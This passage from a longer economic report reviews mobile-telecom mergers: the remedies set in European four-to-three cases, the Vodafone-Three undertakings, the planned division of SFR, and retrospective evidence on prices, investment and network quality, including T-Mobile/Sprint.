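The FCC accepted SpaceX's application for review in November and has not yet decided. If it approves the sale, SpaceX will take over Grain's build-out duties. SpaceX can meet them by building a ground network, with deadlines in 2029 and 2034, or by reaching targets for satellite service in 2029, 2031 and 2036. The satellite option would let it keep the licences without building a ground network. *AT&T to FCC* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Ukrainian groups want the FCC to block the purchase because of SpaceX's restrictions on Starlink service in Ukraine, and that AT&T has asked the agency to examine the purchase closely.

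## Attaching conditions to European four-to-three mergers

The American settlement relied on one company, DISH, to replace Sprint. European authorities have reviewed enough four-to-three mergers since 2012 for us to compare several approaches. The Commission at first asked merging carriers to sell access to their networks, and later asked them to sell spectrum to a company that would build its own network. In 2024 the British authority accepted a promise to invest, along with temporary price limits.

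| Country | Year | Outcome and main conditions | Carriers before | Carriers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2012 | Approved, with access for virtual operators and spectrum for a newcomer | 4 | 3 |
| Ireland | 2014 | Approved, with network capacity for two virtual operators and an option on spectrum | 4 | 3 |
| Germany | 2014 | Approved, with network capacity for a virtual operator, and spectrum and roaming for a newcomer | 4 | 3, then 4 from 2023 |
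| Denmark | 2015 | Withdrawn | 4 | 4 |
| Britain (Three–O2) | 2016 | Prohibited | 4 | 4 |
| Italy | 2016 | Approved, with spectrum, masts and roaming for Iliad | 4 | 3, then 4 from 2018 |
| Netherlands | 2018 | Approved without conditions | 4 | 3 |
| Spain | 2024 | Approved, with spectrum for Digi and an option on roaming | 4 | 3, plus Digi |
| Britain (Vodafone–Three) | 2024 | Approved, with network targets, price limits and wholesale terms | 4 | 3 |

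### Access for virtual operators

In 2012 Hutchison's Austrian company, H3G, wanted to buy Orange Austria for about €1.3 billion. The two companies were the smallest of the country's four carriers. The European Commission feared that the purchase would raise prices, and approved it that December on conditions meant to bring new companies into the market (European Commission, *Commission clears acquisition of Austrian mobile phone operator Orange by H3G*, 2012).

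H3G had to open its network to up to 16 virtual operators for ten years. According to Forvis Mazars' *Hutchison 3G Austria/Orange*, it also had to sign a contract with one virtual operator approved by the Commission before it could complete the purchase. Under H3G's *Commitments to the European Commission* (2012), a virtual operator needed its own brand and a core network, owned or rented. It could not already have a significant radio network in Austria, which ruled out the other carriers.

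The package also offered spectrum to anyone willing to build a fourth network. H3G agreed to sell some of its 2.6 GHz spectrum, and the Austrian regulator reserved low-band spectrum for a newcomer in its 2013 auction. No newcomer applied, and the three remaining carriers bought all the spectrum on sale for about €2 billion. The option to rent H3G's network for ten years, also part of the package, may have given companies less reason to build their own.

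The access commitment took two years to produce a competitor. The cable company UPC, which had signed the required contract, launched its mobile service in December 2014. A month later the supermarket chain Hofer launched a low-priced brand, HoT, which soon became much larger than UPC's service. HoT used T-Mobile's network, although T-Mobile had no obligation to host it. The condition may still have helped indirectly. Once H3G had to admit virtual operators, T-Mobile could expect to lose some customers to them anyway, and it could earn wholesale revenue by hosting one itself.

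T-Mobile bought UPC's Austrian business in 2018, so one of the three carriers now owned the virtual operator the Commission had relied on. H3G's commitment ended in December 2022. As that date approached, the Austrian competition authority, AFCA, reported a growing number of complaints from virtual operators about difficulty finding a host.

For Ireland and Germany, the Commission changed how virtual operators would pay for network access. A virtual operator normally pays its host for what its customers use. Suppose it pays 50 cents a gigabyte and sells a 20-gigabyte plan for €12. A customer who uses the full allowance costs it €10, which leaves €2 for everything else. If the virtual operator instead buys a fixed share of the network's capacity for €60 million a year, an extra gigabyte costs it nothing until that share is full. It has much the same reason as a carrier to cut prices and attract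 customers. But if each customer brings in €10 a month after other costs, the operator needs 500,000 customers to cover the fixed payment.

In Ireland, where Hutchison bought O2 in 2014, two virtual operators could buy up to 30 per cent of the merged company's capacity on these terms. They could also take over some of its spectrum from 2016. UPC (later Virgin Media) and the phone retailer Carphone Warehouse signed up and launched in 2015. Carphone Warehouse closed its service in 2018. Virgin Media stayed in the market but never built a radio network, and Ireland still has three carriers.

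The German merger was much larger, with Telefónica paying about €8.6 billion for E-Plus. The Commission required Telefónica to sell at least 20 per cent of the combined network's capacity before completing the purchase. Drillisch, an established virtual operator that combined with 1&1 in 2017, bought the capacity. Telefónica also had to offer spectrum and roaming to a newcomer. 1&1 used both offers when it decided to build a network, leasing 2.6 GHz spectrum from Telefónica to supplement what it had bought at auction.

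Germany therefore got its fourth carrier back, but this took nine years and caused several disputes. In 2019 the Commission formally accused Telefónica of failing to offer other companies 4G access on the terms it had promised. 1&1 accepted a roaming offer only in 2021, after Telefónica had improved it and the Commission had reviewed the terms. Drillisch's capacity deal probably helped by giving 1&1 a large customer base to move to the new network. The written conditions in Ireland were similar, but both Irish companies had far fewer mobile customers than 1&1, which had 12 million.

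### Assets for a new carrier

The Commission became stricter after Margrethe Vestager took over as competition commissioner in November 2014. Telenor and TeliaSonera wanted to combine their Danish businesses, which would have left three carriers. The merged company and the market leader, TDC, would have served most customers. Telenor and TeliaSonera already shared a radio network, so their merger would have saved less on masts than most mergers would. They offered concessions but withdrew the deal in September 2015. Vestager said that resolving the competition concerns would have required a new fourth carrier to replace the one the merger removed. Denmark still has four competing mobile companies, two of which share a network.

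In Italy, Hutchison and VimpelCom found a company, Iliad, willing to become that fourth carrier. They proposed to combine Hutchison's 3 Italia with VimpelCom's Wind, the country's two smallest carriers, and agreed to sell Iliad enough assets to start a network. Iliad paid €450 million for 70 MHz of spectrum in four bands, including some below 1 GHz. It could take over or share several thousand mast sites, and its customers could roam on the merged company's network while it built its own. The Commission approved the merger in September 2016.

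Iliad launched in May 2018 with a plan at €5.99 a month for unlimited calls and texts and 30 gigabytes of data. It had a million customers within two months and more than ten million by the end of 2023. It lost money at first, but it knew how to enter a market this way from launching Free in France. In 2023 Iliad and the merged company, Wind Tre, put their rural networks into a jointly owned business, so Iliad no longer builds everywhere on its own, though it still sets its own prices.

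The Italian remedy worked better than any other in the table, although Italy had only three carriers for about 17 months between the merger and Iliad's launch. The two merging companies had more spectrum than they needed, so they could give some up without ruining their plans. Iliad's money and experience would be harder to reproduce, since Austria had also offered spectrum to a newcomer and no company entered the market.

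When Orange and MásMóvil combined their Spanish businesses in 2024, Digi bought 60 MHz of their spectrum for €120 million and got an option to roam on their network. Digi already had several million mobile customers in Spain, whom it served over Telefónica's network, and a growing fibre business.

Digi's new spectrum is less suited to building a national network than Iliad's was. It is all at 1.8 GHz or above, so covering the countryside with it would take many masts, whereas Iliad's included a low band. Partly for that reason, Digi paid about 4 cents per megahertz for each person in the country, compared with about 11 cents for Iliad. Digi then signed a long-term agreement with Telefónica that covers roaming and allows the two to share parts of a network. Digi can build its own network in cities, where that saves money, and rent access elsewhere. This may be a sensible business, but Telefónica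 will have some influence over Digi's costs for years, which it would not have if Digi were a full carrier.

MásMóvil had grown through an earlier merger remedy. When Orange bought the broadband company Jazztel in 2015, the Commission made Orange sell part of a fibre network, which MásMóvil bought. A year later MásMóvil bought Yoigo, Spain's fourth carrier. Within a decade of that remedy, MásMóvil had merged with Orange, and the Commission needed another company to take its place.

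### The Dutch merger

T-Mobile's purchase of Tele2's Dutch business is the only merger in the table that the Commission approved without conditions. Tele2, the Netherlands' fourth carrier, had about 5 per cent of the market, and T-Mobile had about 20 per cent. The merger raised the HHI by roughly 200 points, and the merged company was still the smallest of the three remaining carriers. The other two, KPN and VodafoneZiggo, could sell mobile service together with their own broadband and television.

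The Commission opened an in-depth investigation but concluded in November 2018 that customers would probably not pay significantly more. Tele2 had become a less important competitor, and the merged company would still have many customers to win from its larger rivals. This is consistent with the Commission's position that it has no target number of carriers. But Tele2 had bought low-band spectrum in a 2012 auction where the Dutch government reserved some for newcomers. It did not open its 4G network until 2015, so the fourth network the government had encouraged competed independently for a little over three years.

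### What Vodafone and Three promised

In Britain, Vodafone had 21 per cent of mobile customers at the end of 2023 and Three had 10 per cent, while EE had 28 per cent and O2's owner had 27 per cent. These shares come from Frontier Economics' *The Vodafone-Three Merger* (2026), which Vodafone commissioned, and they count virtual operators separately. Based on these shares, the merger raised the HHI by 420 points, about twice as much as the Dutch merger did. The CMA found that the British merger would substantially reduce competition in both the retail and wholesale markets.

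The CMA nevertheless approved the merger on 5 December 2024, on the condition that the companies carry out the network plan they had used to justify it. It thought a better network would eventually make the merged company a stronger competitor to EE and O2. A carrier with spare capacity gains more from attracting customers, and its rivals might have to improve their own networks in response. The CMA's *Notice of acceptance of final undertakings* calls the condition the "least costly and intrusive effective remedy". Clifford Chance's *Vodafone/Three merger approved with behavioural commitments* (2025) describes the decision as a departure from the CMA's long-standing preference for structural remedies.

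The main terms, set out in the CMA's *Final Undertakings*, require the merged company to combine the two networks into one within eight years of completion. The combined network must have a minimum number of mast sites, which the published version gives only as a range of 25,000 to 30,000. The company must also deploy set amounts of spectrum at these sites, from about 95 MHz at the simplest to 415 MHz at the busiest. The CMA and Ofcom will check progress after three, five and eight years, in mid-2028, mid-2030 and mid-2033.

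Ofcom calls this a legally binding £11 billion investment commitment, but the targets are for sites and spectrum, not spending. Such targets are better because a company could spend £11 billion without building much. The total, about £1.4 billion a year, is also a poor measure of how much investment the merger added, since Vodafone and Three would have spent a good deal separately.

The new network will take time to increase competition, so two temporary protections cover the early years. One caps the price of certain plans. For example, the company must keep offering a 25-gigabyte Three plan for £14 a month and a 50-gigabyte Vodafone plan for £21. The cap applies to six such plans, plus two social tariffs for people on benefits, at £10 and £12 a month. All are for customers who already have a phone, so the cap doesn't protect people who buy a phone as part of their contract. Vodafone and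 Three can still raise prices during a contract if they state the increases in advance.

A price limit also protects customers less if prices would otherwise have fallen. If competition would have cut the price of a plan by 5 per cent a year, the frozen price would be 17 per cent higher than the competitive price after three years. Competition can also produce better plans, which a list drawn up in September 2024 can't include.

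The other protection is for virtual operators. New ones can get access on preset terms, with the same quality of service that the company's own customers get, and many existing ones can extend their contracts for up to five years. If a virtual operator and the company can't agree on a contract, an independent adjudicator can decide. The company may turn away new applicants once virtual operators' expected traffic passes a limit of between 15 and 20 per cent of its network's capacity. An applicant must also move all its customers to the company's network, which could deter a large virtual operator that wants to try the service first.

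Both protections last until the CMA and Ofcom confirm that the company has met the three-year network targets. Building late would therefore prolong the price limits, which gives the company a reason to stay on schedule even before any fine. DISH's settlement had no similar mechanism.

### How the British authorities check

The CMA must approve an independent monitoring trustee, whom the company pays. The trustee reports to the CMA every four months and checks the company's data each year. The network targets are also part of one of Vodafone's spectrum licences, so Ofcom can enforce them separately. The CMA can fine the company or take it to court, and anyone who loses money because of a breach can sue.

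This is much closer supervision than the FCC gave DISH, but it has two weaknesses. The published undertakings omit nearly all the site targets, so outsiders will not be able to tell how close the company came to missing them. A site also counts towards the total even if only one of its sectors uses the required spectrum. Masts usually have three sectors, each with antennas facing a different direction, so a site could count while people on two sides of it get little benefit. The company has to report the equipment on every sector, so the CMA should at least be able to see how often this happens.

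### The first year of the merged network

The merger closed on 31 May 2025. Within two months the company was using some of Vodafone's spectrum at nearly 15,000 of Three's sites, which raised 4G speeds by an average of 20 per cent for more than seven million customers. By April 2026 customers of either brand could connect to the other's network at more than 10,000 sites. By February, according to Frontier Economics, this sharing had removed areas without a signal totalling 16,500 square kilometres, about four fifths the size of Wales.

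These early gains came mostly from pooling, which Elliott and colleagues identified as the main benefit of having fewer carriers. The gains are probably real, because they appeared soon after the company switched on the shared spectrum and masts. It is less clear that they required a merger, since Vodafone already shared sites with O2 by contract, and Three with EE.

The figures for 5G are less convincing as evidence for the merger. Between May 2025 and March 2026, coverage rose from 59 to 64 per cent of the population for Vodafone's customers and from 65 to 72 per cent for Three's. But Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026), which measures coverage differently, found that every carrier's 5G coverage rose by at least five percentage points in the six months to January. Average 5G download speeds rose by 38 per cent on Vodafone's network and 9 per cent on Three's in about a year, but Frontier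 Economics doesn't estimate how much they would have risen without the merger.

Both rivals have announced large network investments, as the CMA had hoped, though Frontier Economics acknowledges that they may have planned these before the merger. Frontier Economics also found that prices for plans without a phone had stayed flat or fallen when adjusted for inflation. Official statistics show mobile prices rising, as they were before the merger.

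Vodafone was pleased enough with the results to agree in May 2026 to buy Hutchison's 49 per cent stake. It expects the merger to save around £700 million a year, according to City AM's *Vodafone says UK merger is ‘ahead of plan’*. Those savings benefit Vodafone, but the CMA's case depends on what happens to customers after the price limits end. The limits will end in 2028 if the company meets its first targets on time.

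### Which conditions held up

Requiring the merging companies to sell assets to a new carrier has the best record so far, though mainly because of the Italian case. The authority has to check the buyer carefully once, and after that the new carrier competes mostly because it wants to win customers. With access and investment promises, somebody has to monitor the merged company for years, because it has reason to do no more than the terms require. The German dispute over 4G access began nearly five years after the merger.

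But an asset sale needs a buyer. The authority can't create one, though it can make the companies find one before it decides, as the Commission did in Italy and Spain. If no suitable buyer appears, the merger doesn't go ahead, and customers are no worse off than before. Austria shows the risk of approving a merger before anyone has agreed to buy the spectrum.

Network access is quicker to arrange and can help where a virtual operator already has many customers. It has been a poor way to create a carrier in small countries, and the protection ends when the contract does. Investment promises are the least tested condition, but they suit a case like Vodafone and Three, where both companies had earned less than their cost of capital and the likely benefit was a better network. They do not replace the lost competitor, so customers depend on the three remaining carriers competing hard.

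### The plan to divide SFR

The French authority will have to choose among these approaches when it reviews an unusually structured deal. Bouygues Telecom, Iliad and Orange plan to buy SFR together for €20.35 billion and divide it among themselves. This would leave three carriers in a market with more than 83 million mobile connections, according to *French telcos agree trailblazing €20.35bn M&A deal* (Le Maistre, 2026). The deal consists of three mergers that the companies have linked by contract, as Mann explains, so blocking one could cause the others to fail.

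Splitting SFR among its rivals would increase concentration less than selling it to one of them. Suppose Orange has 34 per cent of mobile customers, SFR 24, Bouygues 22 and Iliad 20, and that SFR's customers are divided in the same proportions as the business as a whole. The split would then raise the HHI by about 800 points, from 2,616 to 3,421. The HHI would rise by 960 if Iliad bought all of SFR and by more than 1,600 if Orange did. Even the smallest of these increases is nearly twice the British one. All three of SFR's rivals would gain from the split, so none has much reason to oppose it or to help a new competitor.

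France has no obvious equivalent of Digi or Drillisch that could become the new fourth carrier, because Bouygues and SFR have bought most of the country's larger virtual operators in recent years, including those of the post office and the bank Crédit Mutuel. Iliad, which became the new fourth carrier in Italy, is one of the three buyers in this deal. The authority could still require the three to sell spectrum, but it might have to look abroad for a company with enough money to build a network. Otherwise it would have to rely on access terms and investment promises, block the deal, or accept three carriers.

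Benoît Cœuré, the authority's president, told *Le Monde* in June that the purchase "ne va pas de soi", meaning that nobody should take it for granted (Satellifacts, *Rachat de SFR*, 2026). Iliad's part of the deal first went to the Commission, probably because Iliad earns more than a third of its EU revenue outside France. EU rules generally leave a merger to a national authority only when every company involved earns more than two thirds of its EU revenue in that country. According to Satellifacts, the authority announced on 15 July that the Commission had passed this part of the deal to France at Iliad's request.

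By then the companies had not formally notified the authority of the deal. In October Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, told SFR's 25 million subscribers that they did not need to do anything before the end of 2027 at the earliest (Delacroix, 2026, *SFR racheté*). Orange confirmed on 27 October that it still expected to complete the purchase at the end of 2027, but it was waiting for rulings in court cases that SFR staff representatives had brought (Boero, 2026, *Rachat de SFR*). That timetable looks optimistic, because the authority's minimum of eighteen months would run into January 2028.

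## Checking afterwards what happened to prices, investment and quality

Economists have repeatedly studied the mergers that the European Commission approved in Austria, Ireland and Germany more than ten years ago. These retrospective studies compare what happened after a merger with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Their results conflict even for a single merger. In Austria, estimates of the effect on prices range from a fall to a rise of as much as 90 per cent. Most of the disagreement comes from which customers the studies looked at, how they dealt with the growth of mobile data, and how many years they covered.

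### Estimating prices without the merger

Mobile prices have fallen in most countries for decades, so a fall after a merger doesn't show that the merger was harmless. Prices might have fallen further without it. Most studies therefore use countries that had no merger as a guide. The simplest way to do this is called difference-in-differences, and it needs only four numbers. These are made up:

| | Price before | Price after | Change |
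|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the merger | €20 | €18 | −€2 |
| Comparison countries | €25 | €20 | −€5 |

If the price in the country with the merger would otherwise have fallen by €5, as it did in the comparison countries, it would have gone from €20 to €15. The actual price was €18, so the estimated effect is €3, or 20 per cent. If instead the price would have fallen by the same percentage as in the comparison countries, which was a fifth, it would have gone to €16, and the estimated effect is 12.5 per cent. The estimates differ because the country with the merger had lower prices to begin with, as Austria did.

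Either way, the method assumes that prices would have kept moving together without the merger. Researchers can check whether prices moved together beforehand, but they can't observe whether that pattern would have continued.

A synthetic control relaxes the assumption a little. The researcher looks for a weighted mix of comparison countries that matches the merging country's history, instead of averaging them all equally. Suppose the merging country's price was €20, €19 and €18 in the three years before the merger. One comparison country charged €23, €23 and €20, and another charged €14, €11 and €14. Neither is much like the merging country, but two thirds of the first and one third of the second gives exactly €20, €19 and €18. If the weighted price is €15 after the merger and the merging country charges €17, the estimated effect is €2.

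Ofcom's *Technical Annexes* (2020), part of a discussion paper on mobile mergers, argues against using difference-in-differences to study a single merger. One country is unlikely to follow the equally weighted average of a group of countries. With only one merger, researchers also can't calculate how much the estimate might vary by chance.

Users of synthetic controls usually deal with that last problem by pretending that each comparison country also had a merger, then checking whether the estimated effect of the real one stands out. This is sensible but has little statistical power. With ten comparison countries, the real merger would rank first out of eleven by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the result could never meet the usual 5 per cent standard. A finding of "no significant effect" on a mobile merger often means that the study could not have detected a moderate effect.

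Both methods also measure a net effect, so an estimate of zero could mean that nothing happened or that lower costs cancelled out weaker competition. For the European mergers, the estimate also includes the effect of the conditions. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (2025) separates a merger's price effect into the parts due to changed costs and changed conduct.

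### The Austrian merger

*Ex-post analysis of two mobile telecom mergers* (Aguzzoni, Buehler and colleagues, 2015) examines T-Mobile's purchases of tele.ring in Austria in 2006 and of Orange's Dutch business in 2007. Staff of the Commission and of the Austrian and Dutch regulators wrote the study, and two outside economists assessed it. It found no price increase in Austria, where the merger cut the number of carriers from five to four. In the Netherlands, where the number fell from four to three, prices rose by roughly 10 to 17 per cent relative to the comparison countries. Some of that increase may have been a delayed effect of KPN's purchase of another Dutch carrier, Telfort, in 2005.

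The later Austrian merger has attracted more studies than any other. *Do Four-to-Three Mobile Mergers Harm Consumers?* (Padilla, Klein and colleagues, 2023) lists them, including price estimates by the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, the competition authority AFCA, BEREC, the bank HSBC, the consultancy Frontier Economics, the economist Georges Houngbonon, and Aimene and colleagues.

| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect on prices |
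|---|---|---|
| RTR (2016) | Baskets of calls and data, against other countries | Smartphone users: up 24% in the first year and 50–90% in the second. Traditional users: no change, then up 22–31% |
| AFCA (2016) | Simulation of two linked deals | Up 14–20% between 2012 and 2014 |
| BEREC (2018) | Baskets, against other countries | Up for light and medium users in 2014 and 2015, with no clear effect from 2016 |
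| HSBC (2015) | Overall tariffs, against Italy | Down |
| Frontier Economics (2015) | Revenue per megabyte, against its earlier trend | Below the trend |
| Houngbonon (2015) | Voice and data separately | Data down 19%, voice up |
| Aimene and colleagues (2019) | Voice and data separately | Data down 42%, voice up 49% |

RTR's figure of 50 to 90 per cent is probably too high. Austrian prices were low before the merger and had less room to fall than prices elsewhere. Padilla and colleagues add that RTR priced different baskets in different countries, which can create a gap even when the price of each service moves identically. They also think a merger is unlikely to cause a price rise six quarters later, because the merged company has an incentive to charge more as soon as the deal closes. That objection is weaker, since the company may hold prices down while it combines two networks or while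 regulators are watching.

AFCA's estimate is useful because it did not depend on data from other countries. The authority simulated how carriers would set prices after the merger and after Telekom Austria's purchase of Yesss!, a discount brand that had belonged to Orange. The estimate depends on assumptions about how customers choose, and it can't separate the effects of the two deals. But it points in the same direction as RTR's estimate, which used a different method with different weaknesses.

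The studies that split voice from data help to explain the rest of the table. On Aimene and colleagues' figures, a customer whose bill was four fifths voice would pay about 31 per cent more after the merger, one whose bill was four fifths data would pay about 24 per cent less, and one with an even split would pay 3.5 per cent more. A study can therefore find a large rise, a large fall or almost no change, depending on which customers it covers. These numbers are shaky, because carriers sell voice and data together and it isn't clear how the researchers divided the revenue. But the general pattern also appears in BEREC's work, which found no effect on high-usage tariffs with its preferred method, synthetic controls.

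BEREC attributed the end of the price effect in 2016 to new virtual operators. The supermarket brand HoT had opened in January 2015, so the timing fits. If BEREC is right, Austrians paid more for about two years before the merger conditions produced the competition they were meant to bring.

### Ireland, Germany and later cases

BEREC found weaker evidence of price increases in Ireland. Its difference-in-differences estimates showed that prices rose in the first six months after Hutchison bought O2, but after that only the high-usage basket stayed more expensive. That later result was no longer statistically significant when BEREC used a basket based on 2014 usage instead of 2013. Synthetic controls did not show any significant effect.

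In Germany, a difference-in-differences analysis showed higher prices for light users in every period after Telefónica bought E-Plus, although the estimated increase varied a lot with the details of the calculation. A synthetic control analysis showed one significant increase for light users, a year and a half after the merger. BEREC now summarises the three cases as "some evidence" of price increases in the short to medium term, despite conditions for virtual operators. That summary is fair for Austria but somewhat overstates the evidence for Ireland.

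The raw data are part of the problem, because different price collections can disagree about whether a country's prices rose or fell. BEREC's figures show German prices rising in 2015 and 2016, but the Irish regulator's figures show them falling, and a study for the Canadian regulator found that seven of eight German baskets became cheaper between 2014 and 2016. Carriers offer dozens of plans, and researchers have to decide which plans, discounts and brands to include. A more sophisticated comparison with other countries can't resolve a disagreement in the underlying data.

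For two later mergers, Padilla and fellow consultants looked at official price indices without building a formal comparison. Italian prices stayed about level for the year and a half after Wind and 3 Italia merged, then fell sharply in 2018, the year Iliad arrived. The consultants took the level period as a sign that the merger had no effect. In a difference-in-differences comparison, however, level prices would count as an increase if prices elsewhere were falling. The 2018 fall is easier to interpret because it was abrupt and Iliad's €5.99 plan is an obvious cause.

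Dutch mobile prices were 5.4 per cent lower one year after T-Mobile bought Tele2, and 2.4 per cent lower after two years. They also fell relative to the rest of the EU, from 7 per cent below the average in 2018 to 23 per cent below in 2020, though the baskets used for the comparison changed between those years. This is the best European example of a four-to-three merger followed by cheaper service, but it was also the one the Commission thought least likely to do harm.

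### Baskets and revenue per gigabyte

Much of the argument is about how to define a mobile price. Lebourges pointed out that fixed baskets miss the extra data people use as it gets cheaper. Austrians used four times as much mobile data at the end of 2015 as at the start of 2013, when BEREC set its baskets, and nearly eight times as much by the end of 2016. The light and medium baskets therefore described fewer and fewer customers.

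Padilla and colleagues prefer to divide the industry's revenue by the amount of data its customers use. Abdirahman and colleagues, who included officials at Britain's statistics office, had suggested this in 2020 as a simple way to allow for quality. Better coverage and faster networks lead people to use more data, so improvements lower the measured price per gigabyte without anyone having to value them separately.

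Like any price per gigabyte, this measure mostly reflects growth in data use. Suppose the average customer pays €20 a month and goes from using 1 gigabyte to using 8. Revenue per gigabyte falls from €20 to €2.50, a fall of 87.5 per cent. If a merger had raised the bill by 10 per cent, the figure would be €2.75, a fall of 86.3 per cent. Nobody could see that difference on a chart, and it is smaller than the effect of data use growing sevenfold instead of eightfold. Yet a customer who only wanted 1 gigabyte would be paying €2 more a month.

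Padilla and colleagues compared how fast revenue per gigabyte fell in the four years before each merger and the four years after, since a fall alone would have been meaningless. The decline sped up in Austria and Ireland, slowed in the Netherlands, and did not change significantly in Germany or the United States. In Italy it did not change significantly until Iliad entered, and then it sped up.

This is a better test, but it has no comparison countries. The Austrian and Irish mergers came just as 4G was spreading, which increased data use in countries without mergers too. In the Netherlands, the baskets make the merger look good and revenue per gigabyte makes it look bad, so it would be wrong to assume that each side always picks the measure that suits it. The consultants respond that the earlier Dutch decline could not have lasted. That may be true, but a similar argument could be made about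 almost any unwelcome trend.

Baskets are better for finding out whether people with modest needs paid more. Revenue per gigabyte, compared with other countries, could indicate whether carriers expanded capacity. A study that combined the two would have to estimate how much customers value extra data and speed, as Elliott and colleagues did in their model of the French market.

### Investment and network quality

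Ofcom used synthetic controls to estimate what three mergers did to investment across the whole industry and to average 4G download speeds. Padilla and colleagues summarise the results:

| Merger | Investment | 4G download speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No effect found | Slower for two years, then no difference |
| Ireland | Lower | No difference for 18 months, then slower |
| Germany | No difference for two years, then apparently lower | No significant effect |

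None of the three shows the improvement that merging carriers promise. But Ofcom's estimates are fragile too. The Irish investment result is no longer statistically significant if the synthetic control uses five years of earlier data instead of three. The synthetic control for Germany gave a large weight to Britain, which had its own mobile merger in 2010. Ofcom's speed comparison accounted for when each country started building 4G, but not for investment or the pace of the rollout.

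The strongest objection is that Ofcom's speed data ended in 2018, before Three finished combining its Irish networks in 2019. Three had been slower than both of its Irish rivals before the merger and later became the fastest carrier in the country. A study that ends while a carrier is still combining its networks will measure the disruption this causes but not the benefit that follows.

The GSMA, the carriers' trade association, found in 2017 that the Austrian merger had improved coverage and speeds. Ofcom pointed out that the study had no figures for Hutchison's 4G speeds before the merger. The study therefore showed only that Austria was faster than the comparison countries afterwards, and Austria may already have been faster beforehand. Its national figures also covered only the market leader, A1, in the earlier period but all the carriers in the later one. The coverage result held up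 better statistically, but the study did not account for the coverage obligations that regulators were attaching to 4G licences at the time.

Amaya and colleagues, also at the GSMA, have since studied a much longer period, from 2010 to 2025. They estimate that mergers raised download speeds by 9 to 11 megabits a second, about 25 per cent of the average over the period. They found that entry by new carriers lowered speeds, slowed 5G adoption, and either reduced investment or left it unchanged. Prices also fell less, and less consistently, after entry than after mergers.

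The speed estimate is plausible because it fits the engineering argument for pooling spectrum, and fifteen years is long enough for companies to combine their networks. The price comparison is harder to accept as a general rule, given what happened when Free opened in France and Iliad in Italy. An average over a handful of entries depends heavily on which ones it includes, and a newcomer that barely gets started counts as much as one that wins ten million customers.

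Simple speed tests show that the merged companies' networks improved relative to their rivals'. Hutchison's Austrian network went from relatively slow to faster than A1's in 2015. Wind Tre, whose two predecessors had both lagged behind, had Italy's fastest network by early 2020. Between 2014 and 2022, Germany rose from 16th to 5th in the GSMA's own ranking of European network performance and Ireland from 26th to 17th, although Austria only went from 14th to 13th. The rankings can't separate the effects of mergers from everything else that happened in those eight years, but they make it hard to argue that these mergers left customers with permanently worse networks.

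### T-Mobile and Sprint

The American merger is more recent, and the two sides disagree more about it. Thomas Hazlett and Robert Crandall, in the Cato Institute's *No Cozy Triopoly*, argue that customers gained. They adjusted the government's index of wireless carriers' prices for inflation, using the price index for all producers. The real price fell by 9.8 per cent in the three years before the merger and by 15.3 per cent in the three years after it.

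Much of the faster fall in real prices came from inflation in the rest of the economy. If a carrier charges $50 throughout and other prices rise by 18 per cent, its real price falls by 15.3 per cent. Between March 2020 and March 2023, American producer prices rose by about that much or more, depending on the index. Customers did benefit when their phone bills stayed the same while other prices rose, but this isn't evidence that competition had become fiercer.

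The three years also match almost exactly the period for which T-Mobile had promised the FCC not to raise prices, so a study of those years measures the combined effect of the merger and the promise. In 2024, after the promise had expired, T-Mobile raised the price of some older plans by up to $5 a line.

The Finnish research firm Rewheel reached the opposite conclusion. According to Total Telecom's *US mobile customers harmed by T-Mobile's Sprint purchase according to report*, it found that American monthly prices had been falling before the merger and afterwards "either stopped falling altogether or fell at a much slower rate", while prices in other countries kept falling. Europe also had high inflation in those years, so this comparison addresses the problem in Hazlett and Crandall's figures. It is still fairly crude. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile blamed for sky-high prices for consumers in the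 US* reports that Rewheel looked at plans with 50 gigabytes of data and at least 1,000 minutes of calls, so its results are a poor guide to prices for people who need less.

Rewheel also found monthly prices two to three times as high in countries with three carriers as in those with four. This gap can't be the effect of losing one carrier. It is far larger than any estimate from the studies of individual mergers or the cross-country regressions, except RTR's highest, and American service was already expensive when there were four carriers.

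Hazlett and Crandall's result and Rewheel's trend can both be true, because a monthly price that stays at $50 has stopped falling in dollars but is still falling after inflation. PhoneArena contrasts Rewheel's finding with a claim by CTIA, the American carriers' association, that the cost of a megabyte fell by 98 per cent between 2012 and 2022. But eight of those ten years came before the merger, and data became cheaper everywhere. Padilla and colleagues found that American revenue per gigabyte fell no faster after the merger than before.

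In 2022, John Asker and Michael Katz, economists who had worked for the merging companies during the review, examined the official price indices. Prices jumped about three months after the merger and then resumed their decline. Asker and Katz suggested that the jump came from Sprint's plans dropping out of the index, not from other carriers charging more. Customers who would have chosen one of Sprint's cheap plans still lost that option, though how much that matters depends on how much worse Sprint's network was. Asker and Katz called their analysis premature because they had only two years of data.

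The evidence that the merger improved quality is much stronger. In January 2020 the four carriers' average download speeds were between 24 and 28 megabits a second, with Sprint the slowest. By July 2023, T-Mobile's average was more than double either rival's, largely because it was using Sprint's mid-band spectrum for 5G. The national carriers invested $63.5 billion in 2020 and 2021, up 8 per cent from $58.9 billion in the previous two years. This increase is weaker evidence of the merger's effect, because carriers around the world were building 5G at the time and T-Mobile had promised the FCC that it would.

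Hazlett and Crandall also looked at share prices. If the merger had let all three carriers charge more, AT&T's and Verizon's shareholders should have gained along with T-Mobile's. From April 2018 to May 2023, T-Mobile's shares rose by 125 per cent and both rivals' fell. This counts against the idea that the merger created a cartel that benefited all three. But share prices can change over five years for other reasons. AT&T, for example, bought the media company Time Warner during that period and then disposed of it at a loss. A stronger T-Mobile could also have taken customers from its rivals even while all three charged more than four carriers would have.

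The debate has changed little since. In *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, a later version of the same work, Crandall and Hazlett (2025) conclude that the data are consistent with gains for customers, a more cautious claim than saying the merger caused them. In its July 2025 statement on UScellular, the Justice Department said that economists and historians would "appropriately" debate whether the long trend towards consolidation had been good for competition and customers.

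My own reading would put more weight on speed than on price here.

### Industry reviews and BEREC's final report

Because so many studies conflict, both sides have turned to reviews of the evidence. Fruits and colleagues say the studies disagree partly because they lack a common price measure and cover different periods. Padilla and colleagues concluded that four-to-three mergers had little or no effect on prices and often improved quality, and that authorities therefore had "no sound basis" for presuming harm.

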